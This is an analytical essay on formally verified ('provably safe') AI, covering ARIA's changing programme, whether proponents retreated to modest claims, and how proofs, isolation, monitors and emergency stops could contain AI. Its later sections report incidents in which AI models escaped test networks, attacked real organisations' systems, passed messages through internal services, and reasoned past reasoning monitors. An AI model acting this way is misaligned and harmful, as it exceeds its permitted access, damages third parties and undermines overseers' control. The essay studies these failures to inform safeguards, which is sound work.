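In the same interview, Dalrymple named a formally verified firewall as his "leading hypothesis for a proof point". A firewall controls which messages pass between a network and the outside world. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires for connections that now run over the internet. AI is enabling more people to carry out sophisticated attacks there. Dalrymple wanted to secure these connections and cited HACMS as evidence that verified software could withstand attack. Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS, was about to become ARIA's chief executive.

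For a water company, the specification might be that no message reaches a pumping station unless an authorised sender wrote it. The world model has to describe computers and network traffic, but not pumps, pipes or customers. The guarantee is equally narrow, because the firewall will let through a command that floods a street if an authorised employee sends it.

The firewall soon stopped being the centrepiece. Ammann did not mention it in the May 2026 thesis, and ARIA listed six example targets in its call for cybersecurity proposals that month, none of which is a firewall. The closest is a control system for a private network, which would ensure that each device can find and reach only the machines it has permission to use.

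### Guarantees for what AI makes

Early in 2026 ARIA also dropped its planned second round of physical applications. It had funded nine teams for the first round, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA said it had wanted to demonstrate a way of offering AI that was much less risky than a general-purpose chatbot. That plan assumed that companies might not make high-risk models openly available. If anyone can use a powerful model directly, a gatekeeper protects only the people who choose to go through it. ARIA said events had proved this assumption wrong.

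In version 2.0 of the thesis, Ammann shifted attention from the AI to what it produces. Code, chip designs, cryptographic components, scientific models and control systems would come with "quantitative guarantees of correctness and fail-safety". A control system can be a neural network, so the programme still includes verifying trained AI. Ammann also kept the idea of limiting harm relative to what would happen if the AI did nothing.

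Ammann suggested aiming for consistency instead of correctness in some scientific models, such as those of epidemics. A proof might show that a model never counts a patient as infected and recovered at the same time, but it would not show that the disease spreads as the model predicts.

Ammann listed whether the AI doing this work is aligned among the programme's open questions. The proof checker protects against false proofs from a dishonest AI, but under the plan AI also helps people write the specifications.

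The programme started with cybersecurity partly because defenders were running out of time. In an open letter, *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), Ammann argued that bug-finding AI helps attackers and defenders about equally, but defenders also have to install the fixes. Proofs could remove whole classes of bugs in advance. She conceded that getting the specification and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

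The call for proposals uses "pure cyber" to mean attacks that consist only of sending bits through wires. ARIA argues that if engineers specify every permitted behaviour and prove that the system stays within it, these attacks will have no vulnerabilities left to exploit. The term excludes tricking employees, exploiting misconfigured systems, tampering with suppliers, and using physical side channels such as a chip's power use. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks. Even complete success would therefore leave most of the present damage, and some attackers would switch to the other methods.

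Two of the example targets would restrict what an AI can do. In one, everything an AI produces, including commands to other software, must pass a fixed series of checks before it takes effect. The proof would show that nothing can bypass the checks, but not that any check gives the right answer. In the other, an AI agent needs an unforgeable token for each file or tool it uses. ARIA assumes that an attacker may take over the agent, and wants to ensure that this gives the agent no new powers.

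These systems still resemble gatekeepers, but they require far less knowledge than the 2024 gatekeeper, which was meant to "fully understand the real-world interactions and consequences" of an AI agent.

| | Version 1.1 (2024) | Version 1.2 (August 2024) | Version 2.0 (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What carries the guarantee | An autonomous AI system | An autonomous AI system | Things that AI produces, including controllers |
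| What it promises | A proven limit on the probability of harm | A proven limit, or an asymptotically correct estimate combined with a search for failures | Correctness and fail-safety, beginning with specific security properties |
| Relative to what model | The AI's surroundings, in a model that people audit | The same | At first mainly code, processors and networks |
| In which domain | Grids, supply chains, clinical trials, mobile networks | The same, with criteria for choosing | Cybersecurity first, physical systems later |
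| For what purpose | Consensus on using powerful AI only through gatekeepers | The same, with more cooperation between countries | A society that can better withstand AI-enabled attacks |

In 2024 Dalrymple already expected the programme to make civilisation more resilient to rogue AI, alongside the international consensus. Ammann later made resilience the main aim because she thought a timely consensus had become less likely.

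### Why ARIA says it changed course

ARIA said it cancelled the machine-learning strand because general-purpose AI was improving so quickly, and gave up on a second round of physical applications because powerful models were already widely available. Dalrymple said the programme chose software because it needed to have an effect sooner and because feedback comes much faster in information technology. A team can attack a new program within days of its completion, whereas a grid operator would be reluctant to let anyone attack its controller.

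ARIA did not concede Dickson's point about modelling the physical world when it made these changes. It said its conviction in the programme's vision was unchanged, let the existing physical projects finish, and planned to return to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improved.

One argument in the cybersecurity call comes close to Dickson's. ARIA considers software defensible because its attack surface is "bounded and, in principle, fully characterisable". Dickson objected that misinformation and engineered viruses lack such a boundary. Someone who agreed with him would have chosen much the same first target, but ARIA may have chosen it for other reasons. Whether the change is a retreat also depends on what the proponents had promised.

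### Results so far

ARIA had planned to spend £20 million on three to six teams that would build verified software and one that would attack it. By November 2026 it was funding eight projects with £22 million, on subjects ranging from the containment of AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices. It was still accepting new proposals.

The teams work in eight-week cycles. They build and verify a component for six weeks, the attackers try to break it for one, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing the next target. The HACMS attackers had six weeks with each version, but ARIA's attackers can watch the work throughout and use far better AI. Teams must publish their specifications and proofs, so outsiders will be able to judge whether a theorem covers what matters.

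ARIA scheduled the first cycle to begin on 1 September, but as of late November its programme page listed no results from the attacks. ARIA also had not announced a finished firewall or a gatekeeper running a physical system.

The earlier strands have produced preparatory work. One team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of their processes and identified promising uses for verified AI, which it is now working with companies to test. ARIA's *Funded projects* also lists many theoretical projects, some now closed, that were meant to lead to a single, dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and certificates.

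Two of the funded theorists, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, published a paper in April 2026 on combining Lyapunov functions. Ammann lists the paper among the works behind the new thesis. A Lyapunov function is a quantity, like the energy of a weight on a spring, that engineers can use to prove that a system stays within limits. If engineers can join the proofs for separate parts, they would not need a single enormous proof for a power station and the grid around it. The cybersecurity projects will run until the end of November 2027, a month before the programme is due to finish.

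## Did the proponents retreat, or was the modest claim there from the start?

ARIA publicly changed its aims and explained why. Some critics suspect that the wider group of proponents has been less open, promising a great deal when they want support and talking about small, sensible projects when somebody objects. We can tell whether anyone did this only by checking who said what and when.

### A yard and a tower

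The philosopher Nicholas Shackel described this way of arguing in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005) and named it after a type of medieval castle. The bailey was a yard where people wanted to live and work, but little more than a ditch and a fence protected it. The motte was a mound with a cramped, unpleasant tower on top that was easy to defend. People withdrew to the tower when attackers came and returned to the yard when the attackers gave up.

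In an argument, the bailey is a bold claim and the motte is a safer one that its proponent retreats to when challenged. Suppose a lecturer says that scientific facts are mere social conventions. When a physicist objects, the lecturer explains that society influences which questions scientists study, which the physicist can hardly deny. The next week, the lecturer again says that facts are conventions.

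There is nothing wrong with holding both a bold claim and a weaker one. The mistake is to treat a defence of the weaker claim as an answer to objections against the bold one. A fair charge of motte-and-bailey therefore has to meet four conditions:

1. The same person makes both claims.
2. The claims really differ, so the safer one could be true and the bold one false.
3. The person offers the safer claim in reply to criticism of the bold one.
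4. The person later returns to the bold claim without having answered the criticism.

Someone who openly drops the bold claim has made a concession, which is what critics usually hope for. The test doesn't require dishonesty, since people can switch between two claims without noticing.

### What readers heard before Dickson's essay

Tegmark and Omohundro made both ambitious and modest claims in their 2023 paper, which includes promises about AGI that never lies and a list of easier problems. In an October 2023 review titled *Provably Safe AI*, the reviewer complained of "mildly conflicting messages" about how much certainty Tegmark and Omohundro were aiming for. They claimed mathematical certainty for their proofs but listed the reliability of sensors as an open problem.

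In the discussion of the review, Omohundro described the core of the proposal as guardrails around dangerous technologies that an AGI might try to control, such as DNA synthesis machines, nuclear weapons and drones. He wrote that the specifications for coarse guardrails are fairly simple. His examples were that programs shouldn't leak memory, expose private information or run forever, and that robots, cars and planes shouldn't crash into things or harm humans. He believed that coarse constraints would be enough to prevent existentially bad outcomes.

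Omohundro therefore didn't start emphasizing infrastructure in response to Dickson's essay, which appeared ten months later. But he was already combining modest specifications with a very ambitious result. Nobody can define "doesn't harm humans", the rule on his list most relevant to human survival, as precisely as a programmer can define a memory leak.

Some supporters read the whole programme modestly. The *July 2024 welcome edition* (2024) of a newsletter on guaranteed safe AI explains that its writer had spent years telling people that formal verification was not what they were looking for, but liked the newer proposals for their "swiss cheese matter-of-degree mindset". A Swiss cheese approach means stacking several imperfect defences and hoping that the holes don't line up.

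Dickson's essay did not change this writer's mind. In the August edition, the writer agreed with much of it but thought that Tegmark and Omohundro had failed to convey the Swiss cheese view. The writer suggested that Dickson would probably be satisfied to hear that guaranteed safe AI was one layer among several and that nobody was promoting a single trick to solve alignment. However, the subtitle of the 2023 paper is "the only path to controllable AGI".

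### Fourteen projects and a happy ending

In August 2024, shortly before Dickson published his essay, Goldhaber and Omohundro published *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*. They thought AI might transform society by 2030, and that people would demand secure infrastructure only after an AI-powered attack brought down something like a power grid. They wanted detailed plans to be ready by then.

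The post describes a potential positive scenario. In 2025, groups adapt Llama 4, then Meta's next language model, to write verified software and hardware. They feed it their existing code and documents, and it returns verified replacements. In this scenario, "the world's software vulnerabilities rapidly disappear." Governments sign treaties that hardware enforces, and GPUs run only AI models whose self-improvement has proven limits. In the longer term, people can ask powerful AI to cure cancer or solve the climate crisis without any risk of runaway self-improvement.

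The fourteen projects that follow are much closer to ordinary engineering. One would translate theorems between formal languages, so that a programmer using Dafny could use the mathematics in Lean. Others would build a library of reusable safety specifications, a formal model of what mechanical engineers know, tamper-evident sensors, and small demonstrations such as a provably secure camera system. Another would show that an adversary with specified capabilities can't push a system into a specified unsafe state, which is the modest claim almost word for word.

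A commenter who had worked in cryptography asked how such projects could lead to that ending. The commenter imagined someone who lives in an impregnable fortress until a hostile AI talks them out of their goals with a convincing but mistaken philosophical argument. Nobody has breached the fortress, yet it seems wrong to call the person secure. Explaining what went wrong requires a theory of human goals and of what it means to subvert them, and the commenter doubted that philosophers would supply one in time.

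Omohundro agreed that these questions were important, but thought people shouldn't try to settle them all now. He suggested starting with precise versions of prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, and of quadratic voting, in which each additional vote on an issue costs more than the last. People could then be confident that their institutions followed the rules they had chosen.

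The commenter noticed that the subject had changed from superhuman AI in the post to implementing votes and markets correctly in the reply. This was a "much lower level of ambition", which made it more feasible but no help against AI-designed bioweapons. The commenter didn't see how it could be an alternative to pausing AI development.

Omohundro answered that "any low level of ambition is just for this initial stage". He thought that later stages could put absolute limits on the world's total computing power, how far AIs can act on their own, and uncontrolled nanotechnology. He would welcome a pause, and had signed an open letter calling for one, but he expected it to buy only a little time, which he thought people should use to work out provable safety.

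Omohundro answered an objection to an ambitious claim with a modest one, then returned to the ambitious claim as soon as the commenter pressed him. But he also openly explained how the two claims were connected, which someone using the modest claim as cover would avoid doing. He left the objection unresolved, though. A perfectly implemented vote doesn't protect the voters from persuasion, and the later stages would face the same problem.

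### A bet on a lock

Project eight is a "provably unpickable mechanical lock". Many front doors are vulnerable to a bump key, which an intruder inserts and taps with a mallet. Omohundro explained that an ordinary lock senses the shape of the key and checks it in the same place, so a lockpicker can feel when a part is in the right position. He wanted designs that separate sensing from checking, so that nothing within the attacker's reach reveals the correct shape.

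Hatfield-Dodds called this project "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach". He offered to bet that nobody would attempt it, or that the attempt would fail in design, in manufacture or when somebody picked the lock. Omohundro declined. He wasn't into betting, he wrote, and he was saying that the projects should happen, not that they would. Goldhaber accepted, and staked $1,000 against $10,000 from Hatfield-Dodds. They agreed on these terms:

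- By the end of 2026, someone must have produced a formally verified design for a mechanical lock, including a proof that nobody can pick it mechanically.
- Someone must have made at least three consistent copies, and the design must allow at least a thousand different keys.
- Lockpickers may study the design in advance. Goldhaber wins if, by the end of 2027, experts have made credible attempts to pick the lock and failed.
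- If nobody makes a credible attempt, or if it is unclear whether anyone really produced the lock, each man gives half his stake to charity.

A member of the team that runs LessWrong agreed to settle disputes. One reader wanted the parties to define "picking" first, and thought a custom-built device that does something no locksmith would expect should probably count, but not a robot arm that takes the key out of Hatfield-Dodds's pocket. Another replied that finding a sound definition is a large part of the difficulty in any formal proof, so they should leave it to the arbiter. Under the final terms, it still isn't obvious whether trying every possible key counts as picking. An intruder with a full set of a thousand keys could try one every ten seconds and be inside within three hours.

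If one ignores the charity clause, Goldhaber's side of the bet was worth taking only if he gave the lock a better than 1 in 11 chance, or about 9 per cent. By April 2025, he had said publicly that his probability was below 10 per cent. He had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months, and none had. He didn't concede, because he was unsure how much AI might speed up the work. As of July 2026, the two had not recorded an outcome, and the first deadline is the end of December.

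If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody tried, the result will be stronger evidence about researchers' priorities than about whether such a lock is possible. It would still be awkward for the programme's supporters, who consider the programme urgent and nearly achievable, because a lock is small, has few moving parts and needs no theory of human biology.

In early 2025 Goldhaber also rejected the charge that guaranteed safe AI was "vaporware", a word for products that companies announce but never deliver. The paper by Dalrymple and colleagues was less than a year old, and no researcher he knew of had promised significant projects in 2024. Several wanted to clarify the concepts first and wait for AI to get better at writing proofs. He admitted that there were no compelling demonstrations yet. His defense fits the advice in his post with Omohundro, which was to prepare for future tools instead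 of building with existing ones. It fits less well with their scenario for 2025, though they had called it only a potential scenario.

### "Much more mundane things"

When Dickson's essay appeared, Omohundro defended the proposal in the comments. He thought critics were attacking "magical" uses of formal methods, such as deciding which DNA is safe, steering cars through cities or detecting bad thoughts in a neural network. He wrote that proofs might help with some of these one day, but "in some sense we mainly want to use proof for much more mundane things".

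His examples were whether a computer performed a calculation correctly, what data someone used to train a model, and who made a component and what has happened to it since. He said that none of this required new physics or mathematics beyond today's graduate students.

Those uses do appear in the 2023 paper, but so does one of the "magical" things, an AI that releases only biological designs that are provably safe for humans. Dickson had quoted that passage, so he was criticizing something the paper did propose. On biology, at least, Omohundro described the proposal as more modest than the version he had published.

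Omohundro also returned to the ambitious claim at the end of the same comment, where he wrote that untrusted AIs could help people build "a *fully* trustable infrastructure". Elsewhere in the thread, he called for an upgrade of humanity's entire infrastructure and mentioned designs for a final state that "would guarantee peace and abundance for humanity".

One reader asked Omohundro whether he was saying that people could prove that a system like the human brain would always do something safe. Omohundro replied that he was focused on protecting infrastructure from AI attacks. The reader was relieved, because this matched their understanding of the 2023 paper. The more recent writing had sounded as though Omohundro now hoped to verify the behaviour of the AGI itself.

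This reader remembered a modest proposal that later became bolder, the opposite of a retreat. Dickson read the same paper and found a promise about how AGI would behave. Each had good evidence, because the paper covers both the hardware and the AGI itself.

The widest gap between the two claims is in another of Omohundro's comments. He denied saying that formal methods could magically find rules for any safety property. He wrote that he and his colleagues were saying that if a system really guarantees a safety property, a proof of this exists, and that making the proof explicit has many benefits where it is practical. Dickson could accept all of that. But later in the comment, Omohundro called the general approach "not optional" and linked it to humanity's survival over the next decade. To get from the first claim to the second, he would have to show that people can build the safe systems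 and find the proofs in time, which Dickson disputed.

Omohundro made real concessions. He gave up certainty about physical failures when he discussed the *Dali*. In the comments on his post with Goldhaber, he wrote that it might not be fruitful to try to bound the behaviour of complex neural networks at all. He still made strict demands of the people who wanted to run them. Their network would have to submit a program or a simple controller with a proof, and a network that couldn't do so "has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting". Another commenter thought that such a rule would almost certainly be "cripplingly uncompetitive" if it applied to every potentially dangerous use.

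### Other explanations

Some of the apparent inconsistency comes from treating many people's views as one position. Seventeen people signed the 2024 paper, and Martinez Suñe told Dickson that different individuals emphasise different claims. If Tegmark speaks of harm that physics makes impossible and Ammann speaks of acceptable risk, neither has retreated. But this can't explain why a single person would make both claims, and people who sign a joint abstract share responsibility for it.

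Omohundro said that the near and distant goals belong to one plan. This is believable, because he described the first stage as preliminary before Dickson's essay appeared. A staged plan can be honest, but evidence for its first stage doesn't automatically support its last. A verified camera network would make a fully trustworthy infrastructure somewhat more plausible, but it would have almost no bearing on whether that infrastructure would bring peace.

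People also change their minds. Someone who has honestly refined a claim will usually say what changed, and won't repeat the old claim a few paragraphs later. Bengio's move from "perfectly safe" to "not an absolute guarantee" looks like an honest refinement in his technical work, although LawZero's broader descriptions are still bold.

Finally, critics may have picked out the strongest wording. Dickson wrote that advocates mostly expected proofs of failure rates of effectively zero, but the passage he quoted in support came from Tegmark and Omohundro alone. When Martinez Suñe objected, Dickson replied that Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 paper doesn't mention probability until near the end. He added that his demand for near-certainty followed from Dalrymple and colleagues' own warnings about adversaries. It is fair to hold Tegmark and Omohundro to their strongest sentences, since they published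 them. Dickson had less reason to attribute those sentences to Dalrymple and colleagues, who defined their guarantees much more broadly in their 2024 paper.

### One verdict per person

Omohundro comes closest to the motte-and-bailey pattern. He answered criticism of his bold claim with the modest one, then returned to the bold one in the same discussion. The charge is fair for what he said about biology but too harsh for his programme as a whole, because he announced its stages in advance and explained how he thought they were connected. He narrowed the subject of the proofs from the AI's behaviour to the machines around it, but continued to promise roughly the same result.

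**Tegmark** has hardly retreated. He moved to a milder claim in the December 2023 talk *Provably Safe AI*, but he was proposing a law there, not answering a critic. His November 2025 talk continued the original plan. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement doesn't mention proofs, but it is a political statement meant for many signatories, so the omission is poor evidence that Tegmark, its organiser, has dropped his technical view. Critics should fault him for not having shown the bold claim to be true, rather than for retreating to a weaker one.

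The same statement is the best recent evidence about **Russell**, who signed it. He said it was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. That demand places the burden of proof on developers without specifying that the proof must be mathematical. As a co-author of the 2024 paper, Russell shares responsibility for its claim that guaranteed safety is necessary. That isn't enough to show that he switches between claims, because co-authorship doesn't reveal how he would answer the paper's critics.

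Dalrymple retreated openly, giving his reasons each time he narrowed the British programme's original promise. In January 2026 he told the *Guardian* that the science needed to make advanced AI reliable was unlikely to arrive in time, given the economic pressure, and that the next best thing was to control and reduce the harm. He was conceding a point about timing, not about what is possible in principle. He also hasn't followed the pattern of retreating and then returning to the original promise.

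Ammann has made the modest claim throughout, from her 2024 interview on The Cognitive Revolution to her 2026 open letter. The bold statement published under her name is in the abstract of the 2024 paper, which presents the approach as necessary. Her own arguments support a weaker claim, so readers who know only the abstract will misunderstand her position.

Goldhaber endorsed both the optimistic scenario and the modest projects, but he also accepted a bet that could prove him wrong. When the work didn't start, he told the public and the man he had bet against that he had lowered his estimate.

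## Can the modest claim do the work of the ambitious one?

Tegmark and Omohundro needed the ambitious claim to show that guarantees are necessary. Their argument depended on an adversary that could exploit any flaw a proof hadn't ruled out, so only proofs would be enough.

If proofs can rule out only certain flaws, in certain components, under stated assumptions, other methods have to protect against the rest, and Tegmark and Omohundro have already rejected those methods. Anyone who agrees that an adversary will find every unproved flaw should conclude that nobody can safely run an AI with only these partial proofs. Proofs can still be a welcome supplement if tests and training offer real protection, as Hatfield-Dodds held in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, but anyone who takes that view can no longer call the other methods inadequate.

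How much a supplement helps depends on whether anyone is trying to cause a failure. Dickson cited an analysis that attributed about a fifth of the risk to Mars missions to software errors. Roughly half of those missions had failed, so perfect software would have cut the failure rate from about 50 to 40 per cent. Correcting the software doesn't make a lander's other faults more likely, but an attacker who is blocked at one point will try another. If a power station's network has five weaknesses and engineers prove that one is gone, the attacker will use the easiest of the other four. The operator gains only the extra difficulty this causes the attacker, which may be considerable if the remaining routes require someone to enter the building.

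### Securing what an AI would need

Omohundro wanted to prevent an AI from doing large-scale harm by securing the computers, laboratories, factories and weapons it would need. If these reject every request that breaks their rules, the AI's own goals matter much less.

The commenter who had imagined an AI building hidden factories called this "a partial solution at best". An AI doesn't need hidden factories to find an unprotected system while most of the world's software remains unverified. In 2026, AI models that got out of their test environments broke into ordinary computers at other organisations. An AI could also deceive someone whose orders the protected machines accept.

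Omohundro answered that the most dangerous period is the interim before all AIs run on proven infrastructure. He would have preferred, in descending order, a world without AI, a long pause, a few strictly regulated government laboratories, or tight controls on chips. He believed it was too late for any of these because an openly available language model could already run on a $90 computer.

He also expected people to demand secure infrastructure only after a major attack, so even if he is right about where the plan ends, they will need other safeguards to get through the worst period without most of the proofs. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present more hopefully, as a "defender's window" in which AI may briefly favour those who fix vulnerabilities over those who exploit them. That is a reason to start verifying important systems now, though the window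 doesn't make the finished infrastructure arrive any sooner.

### The network that was supposed to be isolated

In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. By September, when Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, it had found a fourth. In all four cases the instructions told the model it had no internet access, but an outside company's test environment was misconfigured and the connection was open.

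Engineers could have tried to prove this property:

*No message from the test environment reaches an address outside it.*

The specification is short, and the world model needs to describe only the machines, their connections and the rules that filter traffic, with no biology or psychology. A verifier could check every possible message against the rules.

Whether this would have exposed the mistake depends on where the engineers got the rules. If they had used the settings of the running equipment, the proof would have failed and revealed the open connection. If they had used the intended design, the proof would have succeeded, but it would have described a network that nobody was running. They could also have proved only that a model inside an isolated network can't reach anyone outside. That proof would have missed the mistake too, because its assumption of isolation was false, like the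 assumption in the robot example that the floor was dry.

Anthropic would also have needed its partner to supply both the proof and evidence that it applied to the network in use. Someone would have had to repeat the check whenever the settings changed.

A much simpler precaution would probably have worked too. Before each run, a short program could have tried to contact an outside server and cancelled the run if it got an answer. The incidents are therefore a good reason to check isolation, but a weak reason to use formal proof to do it.

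Proof has a clearer advantage in an incident at OpenAI on 20 September. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an agent in training used a gap in the network filtering to send questions to an outside chatbot. An ordinary connection test could easily have missed this gap, whereas a proof has to cover every kind of message in its formal model of the system. The engineers would still have had to put the service that carried the agent's questions into that model.

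In July, OpenAI's models got out through an internal service that supplied software components, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Agents that were supposed to be separate also used this service to leave each other messages. The engineers might not have thought of these uses. If they had modelled the service as a store from which agents could only fetch files, they could have "proved" that the models couldn't get out and that the agents couldn't message each other through it.

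Isolation doesn't help when the AI is meant to be online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident, in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given a Claude model internet access for a test and the model took unauthorised actions. To rule out such actions, a specification would have to distinguish authorised from unauthorised actions across the whole internet, and the verifier would need information about who had permitted what.

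### Forbidding whatever nobody can bound

One way to close the gap is to prohibit any AI system for which nobody can prove an acceptable limit on the risk. Omohundro came close to proposing this when he said that a network that can't supply a proof shouldn't act in dangerous settings.

The rule is consistent, and it doesn't require anyone to trust an AI. But nobody can write a safety specification for a general-purpose language model, let alone prove a bound, so the rule amounts to an indefinite ban on these models. Some people want such a ban, but they can argue for it directly by pointing out that nobody knows how to make these models safe. The modest claim adds only a list of narrower systems that could be exempt.

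A rule about deployment would also have missed the incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI, which happened during tests and training. To cover them, a rule would have to apply before a developer switches the model on, when there is least evidence about what the model can do. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the September incident, moves the requirement to this earlier point. It proposes that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model improves by trial and error. But this documentation would contain an argument supported by evidence, not a proved bound.

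OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* has a still looser rule. The company won't deploy a model with certain dangerous capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. An internal group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice. If anyone could prove a limit of one in a million, the leaders would have less room for interpretation.

The obvious drawback of a strict rule is that competitors may ignore it. OpenAI has shown that a company can hold back without a proof requirement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, and withheld a model called GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. These delays were short, though, and a ban that holds until somebody can prove a bound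 might last decades. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing or pausing some work, but neither was stopping.

OpenAI has since called for shared thresholds at which developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before going further, arguing that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its rivals. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI left open both the threshold and how to pass it. Even if companies agreed, the $90 computer would remain a problem, because nobody can easily inspect every machine that can run a small model.

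### Combining proofs with tests and monitoring

The alternative is to use partial guarantees where available and other methods elsewhere. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes such a combination, though mostly without proofs. Its safeguards are alignment (training a model to act as its developers intend), isolation, classifiers that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. Their importance changes as more people use the model. The first three columns of the table are based on 日本時事新聞's account, and the last lists what a proof could add.

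| Stage | What the model can reach | Main safeguards | What a proof could cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers | Isolation, monitoring | No message leaves by any route in the model |
| Use by employees | The internet, internal messages, source code | Alignment, classifiers, monitoring | Every action passes through a check, but not that the check judges correctly |
| Public release | Customers' systems as well | Alignment, classifiers, later investigation | The same, but only on systems that OpenAI controls |

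Proofs can therefore contribute most during research. OpenAI relies on isolation at that stage because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Once employees and customers use the model, safety depends much more on alignment, although nobody can prove that the model is aligned.

The emergency stop described in OpenAI's *Control Room* shows how useful, and how narrow, a proof could be. It halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and also halts it if the stop system itself fails. The delay exists because servers briefly store their permission to run the model.

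Suppose, for illustration, that a permission lasts 30 seconds and takes at most 5 seconds to reach a server. After a stop order, the control system sends no new permissions. The last one arrives within 5 seconds and expires 30 seconds later, so all output ends within 35 seconds. The same limit holds if the control system crashes, because it then sends no permissions either. Tegmark and Omohundro's throttled chips use the same principle. The proof would assume that the servers' clocks are right and that every server running the model checks its permission. It would not cover a copy of the model on someone else's computer.

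A proof about the 35 seconds also wouldn't guarantee when anyone gives the order. In the September incident, monitoring raised an alert about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful message, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. Stan reports that the run should have stopped automatically but did not, and that staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. The proof would have covered none of that time. OpenAI says the work now pauses automatically when a monitor detects internet access. Engineers could try to verify that property too.

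Combining safeguards works best when they fail for different reasons. Suppose three safeguards each miss 10 per cent of dangerous actions. If the failures are independent, all three miss one dangerous action in a thousand. But if 2 per cent of dangerous actions come with reasoning that misleads all three, at least 20 in a thousand get through.

Anthropic's investigation found a failure of this kind. In the most serious incident, the model repeatedly reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed this incident because they too accepted the model's reasoning. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour. In a simulated version of the incident, the same model took a severely harmful action about 80 per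 cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Training may have improved the newer models, but it did not guarantee that they would behave safely.

A verified network filter blocks a message regardless of whether the AI believes the world is real, simulated or in urgent need of rescue. The filter can fail because of errors in its model or hardware, but not because of the AI's arguments. This is the best case for partial guarantees in a combined system. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but it still calls secure infrastructure only one of several necessary layers.

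A safety case can show how the layers fit together. For a training run, it might make four claims, each with its own evidence:

1. No message can leave the network described in the model. (A proof)
2. The network in use matches that description. (Automatic comparison and inspection)
3. The services it depends on behave as described. (Attacks by skilled people and AI)
4. If a message gets out anyway, someone or something stops the run quickly. (Drills with deliberate leaks)

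The proof establishes only the first claim, so people still have to audit the evidence for the other three.

In *Towards safety cases*, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unfamiliar complexity. Nobody can combine such varied evidence into a reliable probability of catastrophe, which is the main drawback of the combined approach for anyone who wanted a guarantee. The approach also takes money and time. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing for OpenAI's monitoring at 20 per cent during development, and OpenAI says its stricter evidence requirements slow down releases.

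### Verifying the AI itself

If people could prove that an AI behaves well, what lay outside the protected systems would matter less. Such proofs are a realistic aim for small neural networks that control machines. Ammann proposes neural certificates, mathematical objects that AI learns to construct and a small checker can verify.

Suppose a network steers a drone that starts 10 metres from a cliff. Every second the drone ends up one metre closer or one metre further away. Engineers show that, wherever it is, the chance of moving closer is at most one in four. The certificate is a score that starts at 1, triples with each metre towards the cliff and falls to a third with each metre away from it. On average, one second multiplies the score by at most

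¼ × 3 + ¾ × ⅓ = 1,

so it never rises on average. At the cliff the score would be 3¹⁰ = 59,049. By the same reasoning as for the stock price in Bengio's bound, the chance that it ever gets there is at most 1 in 59,049.

This limit holds however long the drone flies, which is much better than a guarantee that weakens with every step. But the engineers had to check the network's response at every position, and the one-in-four figure depends on the wind. A gale or a false position reading would invalidate that figure.

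For a general-purpose model, nobody knows what the score should measure. Anthropic's investigation shows the difficulty. In July the company said its models seemed to have attacked real targets because they took them for part of a simulation. By September, after rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence and examining the models' internal activity, Anthropic had concluded that this explanation was too generous and that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. For the most serious incident, the evidence from inside the model was still weak. The investigators were specialists with full access to the model, and they were trying to explain only a handful of runs after the fact. To prove good behaviour, they would need a formal definition of it and an argument covering every run in advance.

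Tegmark proposes instead to extract what a network has learned and run it as verifiable code. If such code performs worse than machine learning, as Hatfield-Dodds expected, companies that insist on proofs will lose customers to companies that don't. This objection is much weaker against verified infrastructure. A model can write equally good code behind a verified filter, provided the task doesn't need a connection the filter blocks, and AI is making the filter easier to verify. A regulator could also require a proof for a power-grid controller, so that every supplier bears the cost, but no supplier could meet the same requirement for a general-purpose assistant.
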